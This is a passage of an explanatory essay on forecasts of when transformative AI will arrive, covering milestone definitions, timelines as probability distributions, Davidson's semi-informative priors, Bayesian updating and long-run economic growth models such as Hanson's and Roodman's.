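# Timelines for transformative AI and the role of intuitive disbelief in forecasting

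## What is being forecast and what intuitive disbelief is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers, economists, AI companies and forecasting groups have published estimates of when it will arrive that differ by decades. Many people immediately reject the earliest dates because such a large change within a few years sounds like science fiction. Intuitive disbelief means rejecting or discounting a forecast because its content feels absurd, before or instead of weighing the argument for it. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on what the forecaster claimed, and forecasters make quite different claims.

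### The milestones

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, traces the definition of transformative AI to a 2016 article by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. That definition is based on the AI's effects and doesn't specify what the system can do. Forecasters who need something measurable often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large share of cognitive work instead. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a looser test of his own. The AI must be capable of taking over the world if its goals were wrong, and it must double the rate of scientific and technological progress.

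Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ on how much work counts as "most" and which people are the comparison. The panel survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Other definitions are loose enough that people already argue over whether current systems meet them. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from the valley and can later agree that they have climbed above it, but they cannot name the step at which they entered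 it. The concept is useful for planning while AGI is still distant, but much less useful for forecasting the year it will arrive.

AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, uses high-level machine intelligence as the milestone in its surveys. It defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a weaker standard. Sarma and colleagues list that weaker version in their definitions. A reader comparing two dates for "high-level machine intelligence" therefore has to check which definition each one uses.

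The narrowest of the four milestones is what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also tracks an earlier milestone that covers only coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this the Automated Coder, and defines it as the point when the leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company while the rest of society carried on as before. Forecasters care about it because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which speed it up further. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI that can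 do nearly everything better than people to follow soon after. Someone who doubts this feedback can expect a superhuman AI researcher early and still think everything else will come late.

Two people can agree about the technology and still give dates far apart. Suppose a computer scientist and an economist both expect a laboratory to have AGI by 2030. Asked when "AI will arrive", the computer scientist says 2030, while the economist, thinking of the labour market, says nothing major will happen until 2045. As Sarma and colleagues point out, both can be right, because a capability first exists, then spreads into products and workplaces, and only later affects productivity or employment. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the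 economist's fifteen years might be too long, but that would be a disagreement about the speed of adoption and wouldn't change the 2030 date for AGI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues are at the early end of current forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

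Slow adoption cannot easily account for the 56 years between those last two dates, because AI Impacts defines full automation by whether machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues describe the milestone as also requiring economic deployment, but that definition does not. And if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left over. The researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that different respondents answered the two questions in the 2023 round, so nobody had to reconcile the dates. Some of the spread in published forecasts probably also comes from the questions asked, and would remain even if forecasters agreed completely about AI.

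### A timeline is a probability distribution

In forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, and it doesn't determine the rest of the distribution. Someone with a median of 2040 might put 15% on arrival by 2030, 35% on the decade after that, and 50% on later dates or never. That person can, without contradiction, expect the milestone not to be reached by 2030 and still think early arrival almost as likely as rolling a six with one die.

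Real timelines peak fairly soon and have a long tail to the right. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. He gives about a one in five chance that it arrives in the next five years, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and is known for short timelines, was hardly more certain in the forecast that Ord discusses, which predates the November update. He thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of reaching it by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

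Confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median has already caused misunderstanding. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord complains that many news outlets had reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. He observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

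A median can also move later without any news. If the forecaster who gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 reaches 2031 without seeing it, the forecaster has to scale the other 85 points up to 100. The new median is the date at which the old distribution reached 57.5%, some time after 2040.

Some published medians are conditional. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median year of 2050 applies only if they do. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance that a median implies gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the unconditional median lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The multiplication is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers. For its surveys, AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. As *How should we analyse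 survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains, an analyst then has to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps take judgement.

### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

Many of the early forecasts rest on quantities that grow exponentially, meaning they multiply by the same factor over equal periods of time. If a quantity starts at N₀ and takes a time d to double (its doubling time), it reaches N₀ × 2^(t/d) after a time t.

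A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 4 after one year and 1,024 after five. Someone who watches the first year and expects the same increase of 3 every year will predict 16 after five years. Halfway through the five years, the quantity has reached only 32, about 3% of its final value, and the last six months add half of that final value.

On an ordinary chart ten centimetres high, the first half of this history lies within the bottom three millimetres and looks flat. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. Each doubling then rises by one centimetre, and the curve becomes a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upwards means that growth is speeding up. The straight line describes only past growth, and no choice of scale can show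 whether that growth will continue.

Under exponential growth, a small change in the growth rate can greatly change a forecast date. With a doubling time of four months, the same five years would hold fifteen doublings and end at 32,768. The date depends less than one might think on how much of the quantity transformative AI requires. Someone who believes it needs ten times as much as someone else does will put the date only about 3.3 doublings later, or twenty months at the original pace. So if the growth holds, an argument that today's systems are still far from the goal may push the date back less than it seems to.

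### The outside view

Another way to forecast, the outside view, ignores such details and starts from the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* reports an attempt to do this for transformative AI using only how many years people have been trying, how many researchers and how much computation they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. The central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimates, which add detailed arguments about computing power, expert opinion and economic history, are slightly higher for 2036 (more than 10%) but much higher for 2060 (about 50%) and 2100 (about two thirds).

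The weak point of the outside view is the choice of reference class. AI could belong with technologies whose inventors promised too much, or with the few inventions that changed how everyone lived, and the base rates for those two groups are very different.

Superforecasters are best known for using base rates well. They have top records in scored tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Over many forecasts, events that a good forecaster rates at 15% should happen about 15% of the time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that some superforecasters qualify through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a continuous online tournament, and cites research finding that superforecasters stay accurate over several years. This is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve soon and have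 many precedents, but it is much less certain that the skill carries over to an event without precedent. Sarma and colleagues mention a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured argument.

### Three sources of disbelief

Three people might dismiss a forecast of transformative AI by 2032 as absurd for different reasons. One thinks upheavals on this scale are very rare and wants stronger evidence before believing in the next. Another pictures the coming years adding about as much progress as the last few did. The third suspects that the forecasters have money or reputation at stake. Evidence that would persuade one of them may not persuade the others.

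A low prior for extraordinary claims is good practice, because rarer events need more evidence to be credible. Karnofsky, who sympathises with intuitive disbelief, has a sceptic express it as "This is all just too wild." Such disbelief is reasonable when the low starting probability comes from a relevant base rate and rises as evidence comes in. It is a mistake to use the feeling of wildness in place of a base rate, or to start with a probability so low that no realistic evidence could shift it. Karnofsky's sceptic also won't trust even a good argument on so strange a subject, and wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts agree. Karnofsky answers that no established field studies the question, and that if everyone ignored ideas that lacked a consensus, true ideas could never gain one.

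Psychologists use the term exponential growth bias for the arithmetic error of adding where a quantity multiplies. The person who predicted 16 when the answer was 1,024 made this error, which involved no opinion about AI. Doubting that a trend will last is different and often sensible, because growth in the real world runs into limits of money, materials or demand. A sceptic who expects a curve to flatten, and can say what will flatten it, has not made this error. People who expect the trend to continue can also make mistakes, by extending the straight line on a logarithmic chart far past the point where anything supports it.

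Distrust is doubt about the source of a forecast. Karnofsky compares asking AI developers when transformative AI will arrive to asking oil companies to forecast climate change, because developers know part of the picture but forecasting AI is a different activity from building it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gives more specific reasons for distrust. Many of the loudest warnings of November 2026 drew on a report about the pace of research at the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, METR's access depended on the company's cooperation, and the people issuing the warnings belong to a small circle. Readers who cannot see the data have good reason to discount the warnings somewhat.

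Insiders reply that they mean what they say. "This is not a marketing stunt," wrote Jacob Coxon as he resigned from Anthropic, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He added that executives tone down their fears for the press. An insider's assurance cannot settle whether insiders are sincere, though Coxon is unlikely to be promoting two former employers he attacked as he left. Scored predictions are better evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that company leaders had been a little too optimistic, while superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked fairly well. Todd had himself argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has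 some stake in the result, and 18 months of progress cannot confirm anyone's date for transformative AI. Still, his comparison is evidence against treating a commercial interest as proof that a forecast is inflated.

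## Whether a forecast that sounds too wild deserves a low prior

Even a forecaster with nothing to gain can face the objection that transformative AI is too big a claim to accept on ordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky thinks this reaction usually rests on an argument that the claim is very unlikely when viewed another way, perhaps oversimplified but still relevant, however good the case for it. For example, a founder who expects her startup to become the next Google may have a business plan with no visible flaw, but hardly any of the huge number of startups end up like Google. That record gives us a prior, the probability a person assigns to a claim before looking at the particular evidence for it. The founder then has to explain what makes her company different.

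People have proposed priors for claims about AI ranging from less than one in ten million to about one in five, so choosing the right one matters a great deal.

### A rule that is almost always right

Most predictions of radical change fail, so a person who rejected all of them would usually be right. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes characters with similar records, including a security guard who attributes every noise at night to the wind and a futurist who dismisses every announced breakthrough. Alexander supposes that they are right 99.9% of the time, and observes that a rock with the same verdict painted on it would be just as accurate.

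Suppose that one of 1,000 predictions of radical change is true. A futurist who rejects them all is right about 999. An analyst who studies them and accepts 20, including the true one, is right about 981. The futurist is more accurate overall, but each prediction the analyst accepts has a 5% chance of being true, fifty times the original rate. The analyst's selection is therefore more useful if missing the real upheaval would do more harm than 19 false alarms.

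Alexander objects that the futurist would give the same answer whether or not an upheaval was coming, so his answer adds nothing to the base rate. Ten futurists who all follow the rule add nothing either, though an audience that counts how many of them agree will feel much surer. Likewise, an enthusiast who has announced AGI every year since 1990 gives no information by announcing it again.

The 99.9% is Alexander's assumption, and the true failure rate for ambitious technological predictions is unclear. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) listed counting such predictions from about 1850 to 1920 as future research. Karnofsky argues that AI's history of failed promises is shorter than people remember. Citing a review of past AI forecasts, he says the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts talked of human-level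 AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. If he is right, the field made one large mistake about human-level AI, which is some reason for caution but much weaker evidence than a thousand failed predictions would be.

### How far evidence can move a 1% prior

Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after seeing evidence are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

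A 1% prior means odds of 1 to 99. Evidence ten times likelier if the claim is true turns them into 10 to 99, and the new probability is 10/109, or about 9%. The claim is still probably false, but it is no longer one to ignore. Here is the same evidence applied to other priors:

| Prior | After one piece of tenfold evidence | After two independent pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
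| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

Two people can therefore agree completely about the evidence and finish at 1% and 53% without either reasoning badly. Showing the sceptic the same evidence again will not help, because the last column requires independent pieces of evidence. Two forecasters who extend the same chart provide only one piece between them. The sceptic also cannot reasonably stay at 1% while fully expecting later evidence to be convincing, a point the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed.

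### Whether this century would have to be special

The smallest priors come from the argument that only one century can be the most important. The philosopher William MacAskill developed it in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, a paper on whether people alive now have more influence over the long-run future than people at any other time. In Karnofsky's simple version of the arithmetic, humans have been around for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

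Karnofsky estimates the probability at 15–30%. To get from a prior of 1 in 100,000 to even 15%, he would need evidence that is about 18,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

People sometimes accept claims with priors this low. A newspaper report is enough to convince a reader that a particular lottery number won, despite odds of millions to one against it, because the newspaper would hardly ever print that number if it had lost. Arguments that one's own time is pivotal are much less reliable than newspaper reports of lottery results. Many people throughout history have thought their cause hugely important, and as Karnofsky says, most of them have to be wrong.

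His main reply is that nobody has to treat the present as a century picked at random. In an earlier essay, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argued that anyone who expects civilisation to last billions of years must also think that people alive today are among the very first humans. The conclusion is much the same whether our descendants take 100 years or 100,000 to spread through the galaxy, since both are a tiny part of a billion years. Expecting humanity never to spread avoids this conclusion, but that is also a striking prediction to make about billions of years, less than a century after the first spaceflight.

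This is a good answer to the 1 in 10 million figure, but it helps less with any particular century, because "among the first" still covers thousands of them. If there is a 10% chance that a stable galaxy-wide civilisation begins within the next 10,000 years, each of those 100 centuries has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky accepts that his estimate is still about 100 times higher than this. He points to other signs that the period is unusual, including a calculation that economic growth cannot continue at its present rate for more than about 80 more centuries.

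The remaining gap counts against the claim that this is the most important century, which is a much larger claim than a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. If transformative AI arrives, Karnofsky gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a civilisation lasting billions of years. Someone could reject both of these steps and still expect AI to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

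The relevant base rate is then how often changes of that size happen. Two in 10,000 years is about 2% per century if every year has an equal chance. Davidson also assumes two such events, but makes each year's chance proportional to its technological progress, which gives recent years more weight because most progress is recent. He gets an upper limit of 1 in 130 per year, or slightly over 50% per century. So the base rate could be anywhere from 2% to about 50%, depending on how the chance of such events is spread over history, and Davidson warns that there may be no true precedents.

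### Arguments that somebody went looking for

A person who has settled on a prior still has to decide how much a persuasive argument should change it. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere, who forecasts with a group called Samotsvety, thinks such arguments deserve less weight than they seem to. He is disputing very high estimates of AI catastrophe, such as 80% by 2070, but the same reasoning applies to early timelines.

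A small and intelligent community has spent a long time producing arguments about AGI, and according to Sempere no community has put the same effort into counterarguments. People who find the idea ridiculous work on something else. One of his fellow forecasters compares this to Christian apologetics, where many more people defend the faith full time than attack it, so a newcomer finds a polished answer to every common objection. Sempere adds that newcomers to AI risk tend to have objections that differ from one another's, so advocates can answer each person separately without anyone weighing all the objections together.

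Selection shrinks the likelihood ratio of a persuasive argument. Suppose that people make a persuasive case for 90% of true claims of this kind and 9% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then ten, so a persuasive case raises a 1% prior to about 9%. If dedicated advocates can make an equally persuasive case for 45% of the false claims, the ratio drops to two and the same prior rises only to about 2%, even if the argument is word for word the same.

 

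The forecasters whom Sempere quotes concede that the same discount would have applied to unpopular scientific theories that later proved right. One of them remembers that defenders of evolution had similar collections of ready answers to creationists. The discount should also be smaller for measurements that opponents can repeat, although people choose which measurements to publicise too. Allowing for selection moved Sempere away from near-certainty, but he still puts about 40% on advanced power-seeking AI systems becoming possible and affordable to build by 2070.

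### What absurdity is evidence of

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published several blog posts about what he called the absurdity heuristic, the habit of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike anything in one's experience. In *Stranger Than History* he asks the reader to imagine living in 1901 and choosing between two lists. One contains things he made up, such as a colour that makes people fall upwards when painted on them. The other contains facts, including an absolute limit on speed and a worldwide network of billions of adding machines. A reader in 1901 could hardly have told by intuition which list was true.

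Yudkowsky's exercise suggests that, among strange claims, how strange one feels is a poor guide to whether it is true. It gives no reason to raise the probability of a claim because it is strange, since he chose his facts knowing how the century turned out, and far more of the claims that would have sounded absurd in 1901 were false than true.

*Why Is the Future So Absurd?* suggests that hindsight leads people to expect fewer surprises in the future than there were in the past. History books explain each change so well that readers forget how few people predicted it. If this is right, people intuitively underestimate how much change is normal, and anyone who wants a base rate should calculate one.

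### Davidson's prior, step by step

Davidson asks what a person should believe if they went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns how much research and computation has gone into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

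The simplest approach is a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the rule also implies that the field's founders had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, and hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that quickly.

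Davidson therefore replaces the opening 50% with a lower first-year chance, which he writes as 1/N. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is

1/(N + n).

This version gives the opening guess a standard weight. Giving it more weight would make each failure count for less. With N = 300 and n = 64, the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/364. The chance of another failure is 363/364 in the first year, 364/365 in the second, and so on for 16 years. Multiplying these fractions cancels nearly everything and leaves 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4.2%.

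The 64 failures make little difference. Without them, the same opening guess would give 5.1% over 16 years. The opening guess matters far more. With the failures counted, a first-year chance of 1/100 gives 8.9% by 2036, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. Since a first-year chance of 1/N means even odds within about N years, a person who says 1.5% must have thought at the outset that AGI had only even odds of arriving within about a thousand years. Decades of failed attempts are a weak argument for a number that low.

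Davidson bases his 1/300 on several comparisons, all of which he considers fairly weak. He most trusts the comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for having picked only successes, he estimates a 25% chance of success within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. The data on famous mathematical conjectures are better and give about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution in any year, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

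A sceptic might count from an earlier date, because people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC equally cuts the 4.2% to 0.22%. Weighting the years by population, economic growth or technological progress is more sensible, because so little happened in most of them, and gives about 3%.

### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years measure effort only crudely when a field is growing fast, so Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one attempt. He sets the odds so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, would get the same answer as before. AI research was growing at about 11%, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 past years then count as about 159 and the next 16 as about 40. The extra past failures lower the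 chance of success by 2036, but the extra future attempts raise it by more, so it rises overall to 40/498, or 8%.

He then counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system. Computing had become about a hundred billion times cheaper since 1956, and he expected it to become a hundred times cheaper again by 2036. The estimate is 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. His central estimate for computation rises to 15% when he adds comparisons with the brain and with evolution, some of which begin the count only recently.

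For his final estimate, Davidson gives 30% weight to each way of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible, then reduces the weight of any version that would have made AGI likely before 2020. This gives a probability of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, which are the outside-view estimates that Karnofsky cites. Other inputs that Davidson finds reasonable give anywhere from 1% to 18% by 2036. The later figures rise slowly partly because he assumes that growth in researchers and computation slows after 2036. Epoch AI's explanation of the model, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), puts the year when the probability reaches 50% after 2100.

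Karnofsky's burden of proof is modest compared with these figures. Moving from 13% to his 50% by 2060 requires evidence about seven times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong, and moving from 20% to two thirds by 2100 requires a factor of eight. Forecasts for the next few years need stronger evidence. An 8% chance spread evenly over 16 years leaves about 1% for any two of them, and raising that to 50% requires a factor of about 100.

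The 8% is also out of date. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, with his other assumptions unchanged. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten would raise that to about 33%. He deliberately left what AI systems can do out of his model, so almost anyone following the field has evidence to add that would raise or lower the estimate.

### What reviewers objected to

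Davidson published three academic reviews with the report. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected that a final probability of 7.3% was much more precise than the vague judgements behind it. Davidson agrees that digits after the first significant figure mean little. The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout the text.

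Joe Halpern, a computer scientist, was uncomfortable with using a single probability because it doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who knows a coin is fair gives heads 50%, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin. Likewise, 8% could be based on many precedents or on almost nothing. Davidson's range of 1–18% partly shows which, but it comes from his own choice of inputs. Halpern nonetheless thought the report seemed the most serious attempt at the question. Readers have since disagreed about whether the reviews were damning, but these objections are about how to express uncertainty, and none of them implies that 8% is too high or too low.

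A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* made the more basic complaint that building AGI has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson can partly answer this. He sets the first-year chance by asking how likely success is over several decades, so counting in months instead of years changes almost nothing. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. But he judges the chance over several decades from loosely similar cases, and changing the unit doesn't make that judgement more reliable.

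In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco examined how much Davidson's prior contributes to Karnofsky's forecast. They combined the prior with a survey of AI researchers and a computing-power forecast by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra. Their methods gave 11–42% for transformative AI by 2060, below Karnofsky's 50%, though they still judged his figure reasonable. When they gave more weight to sources with narrower distributions, Davidson's prior received only 5% of the weight. That method favours more confident forecasts, and Davidson had deliberately made his distribution wide. A reader who distrusts both the survey and the computing-power forecast has little reason to adopt Karnofsky's 50% and would start from something closer to 13%.

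## What economic history and growth theory imply

Economic growth provides a test separate from the earlier priors, which came from the history of AI and other inventions. In her computing-power forecast, Ajeya Cotra counts AI as transformative if it raises growth in world output to 20–30% a year. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that strong economic reasons to expect 3% a year until 2100 would rule out such AI this century, however good the technical arguments for it.

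Davidson calls growth of more than 30% a year explosive. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in 2.6 years. Over a 40-year working life, 2% growth slightly more than doubles output, while 30% growth multiplies it by about 36,000, a figure people understandably find absurd.

### Steady growth is recent

Income per person in the most technologically advanced countries has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. Nobody alive remembers anything else. Over a longer period, the estimates of total world output that Davidson uses look very different:

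| Annual growth | Doubling time | When world output first grew this fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 2,300 years | about 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | 230 years | about 1400 |
| 3% | 23 years | shortly after 1900 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | never |

The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had been shorter in the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years and ended in the 1940s. That third rise didn't happen, so the simplest version of the pattern has already failed. Davidson still thinks 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise. When forecasting the next few years, he relies more on the recent figures, and he gives the longer history more weight the further ahead he looks.

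Economists who forecast growth mostly rely on the recent period. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, their average forecast was that income per person would grow 2.1% a year until 2100, and all were at least 90% sure that average growth would stay below 5%. However, the organisers showed them growth figures only for 1900–2000 and did not ask about explosive growth or mention AI. The economists rated their own expertise on the question at about 6 out of 10. Their answers are good evidence about how fast incomes will grow if nothing fundamental changes.

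### Why 2% growth has to end

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates what happens if 2% growth simply continues. After 8,200 years, output is

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without moving faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's entire world economy.

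In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds to readers who objected that economic value doesn't have to use up material. A better film can be worth more than a worse one without containing more atoms, so the limit on growth is less strict than a limit on steel or energy. But the objection works only if people come to value what they can do with a single atom more than everything the world now produces. Karnofsky doesn't call this unimaginable, but he says it would be a far more radical change in human life than any in history so far.

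The calculation shows that 2% growth is a temporary phase, since 8,200 years is less time than people have been farming, but it gives almost no information about when the phase will end. Karnofsky recounts in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that some readers told him to call them in a few thousand years. Their objection is reasonable for a forecast of this century, because another 75 years at 2% would multiply output by only 4.4, which would not approach any physical limit. The calculation also does not favour acceleration, because growth could also end in stagnation or collapse. It refutes only the idea that steady growth is the natural state of an economy and that any departure from it needs extraordinary justification.

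### Hanson's growth modes

If growth has changed before, the pattern of past changes might indicate what comes next. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output as a few long periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time. His preferred version, revised in 2000, has three:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
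|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The world economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next mode of growth brings a similar speedup, the economy will double roughly every two weeks.

Two transitions are very few to generalise from, and the dates are less reliable than the speeds. Hanson got 1976 or 1996 for the next transition by assuming that industry lasts for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did. Both dates had already passed when he revised the paper. He got 2072 when he used the growth of animal brains as the comparison. He also checked what his preferred model would have predicted from data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when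 it actually grew 37-fold, and it dated the full arrival of industry to 2060 instead of 2020.

Growth since then has not supported Hanson's account. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year. Hanson attributed the actual doubling time of about 15 years to a slow transition that was still under way. If so, growth should have kept rising, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. In the December 2000 version, Hanson was already more cautious, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

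### Roodman's curve and the year 2047

Another possibility is that growth has sped up continuously, because a larger economy has more people to think of new ideas. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve of this kind to world output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out chance events, its equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

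If B is positive, however small, output becomes infinite at a finite date. When B = 1, for example, doubling output also doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. These times add up to only 200 years, by which point output has doubled infinitely many times. In general, output becomes infinite 1/(B × g) years after the growth rate is g.

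The points Roodman gives along his fitted curve correspond to a B of about 0.56, so each doubling of output takes about two thirds as long as the last. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, for a world output of $1.6 billion, to 2019, when output was $74 trillion. To allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, he added random shocks and ran the model 10,000 times from each end of the data. In half of the runs from 10,000 BCE, output had reached infinity by 1527. In the runs from 2019, the median year for this was 2047, give or take 16 years, and output was practically certain to reach infinity eventually.

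Output cannot be infinite. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made a similar projection for world population and, evidently as a joke, dated the infinity to Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman takes the infinity in his own projection as a sign that the equation stops being accurate at some point. For example, new inventions take time to spread, and this delay is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the model produced a boom followed by a crash.

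The model fits worst in the period that matters most for a forecast. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to data up to a given year and compared its prediction for the next figure with the actual one. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near or above the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, so the economy grew faster in the industrial era than a smooth acceleration would suggest. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. A smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of more than 6% in 2019, but growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged under 4%. It would therefore be a mistake to date transformative AI to the 2040s because of this curve.

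### How much the ancient data can support

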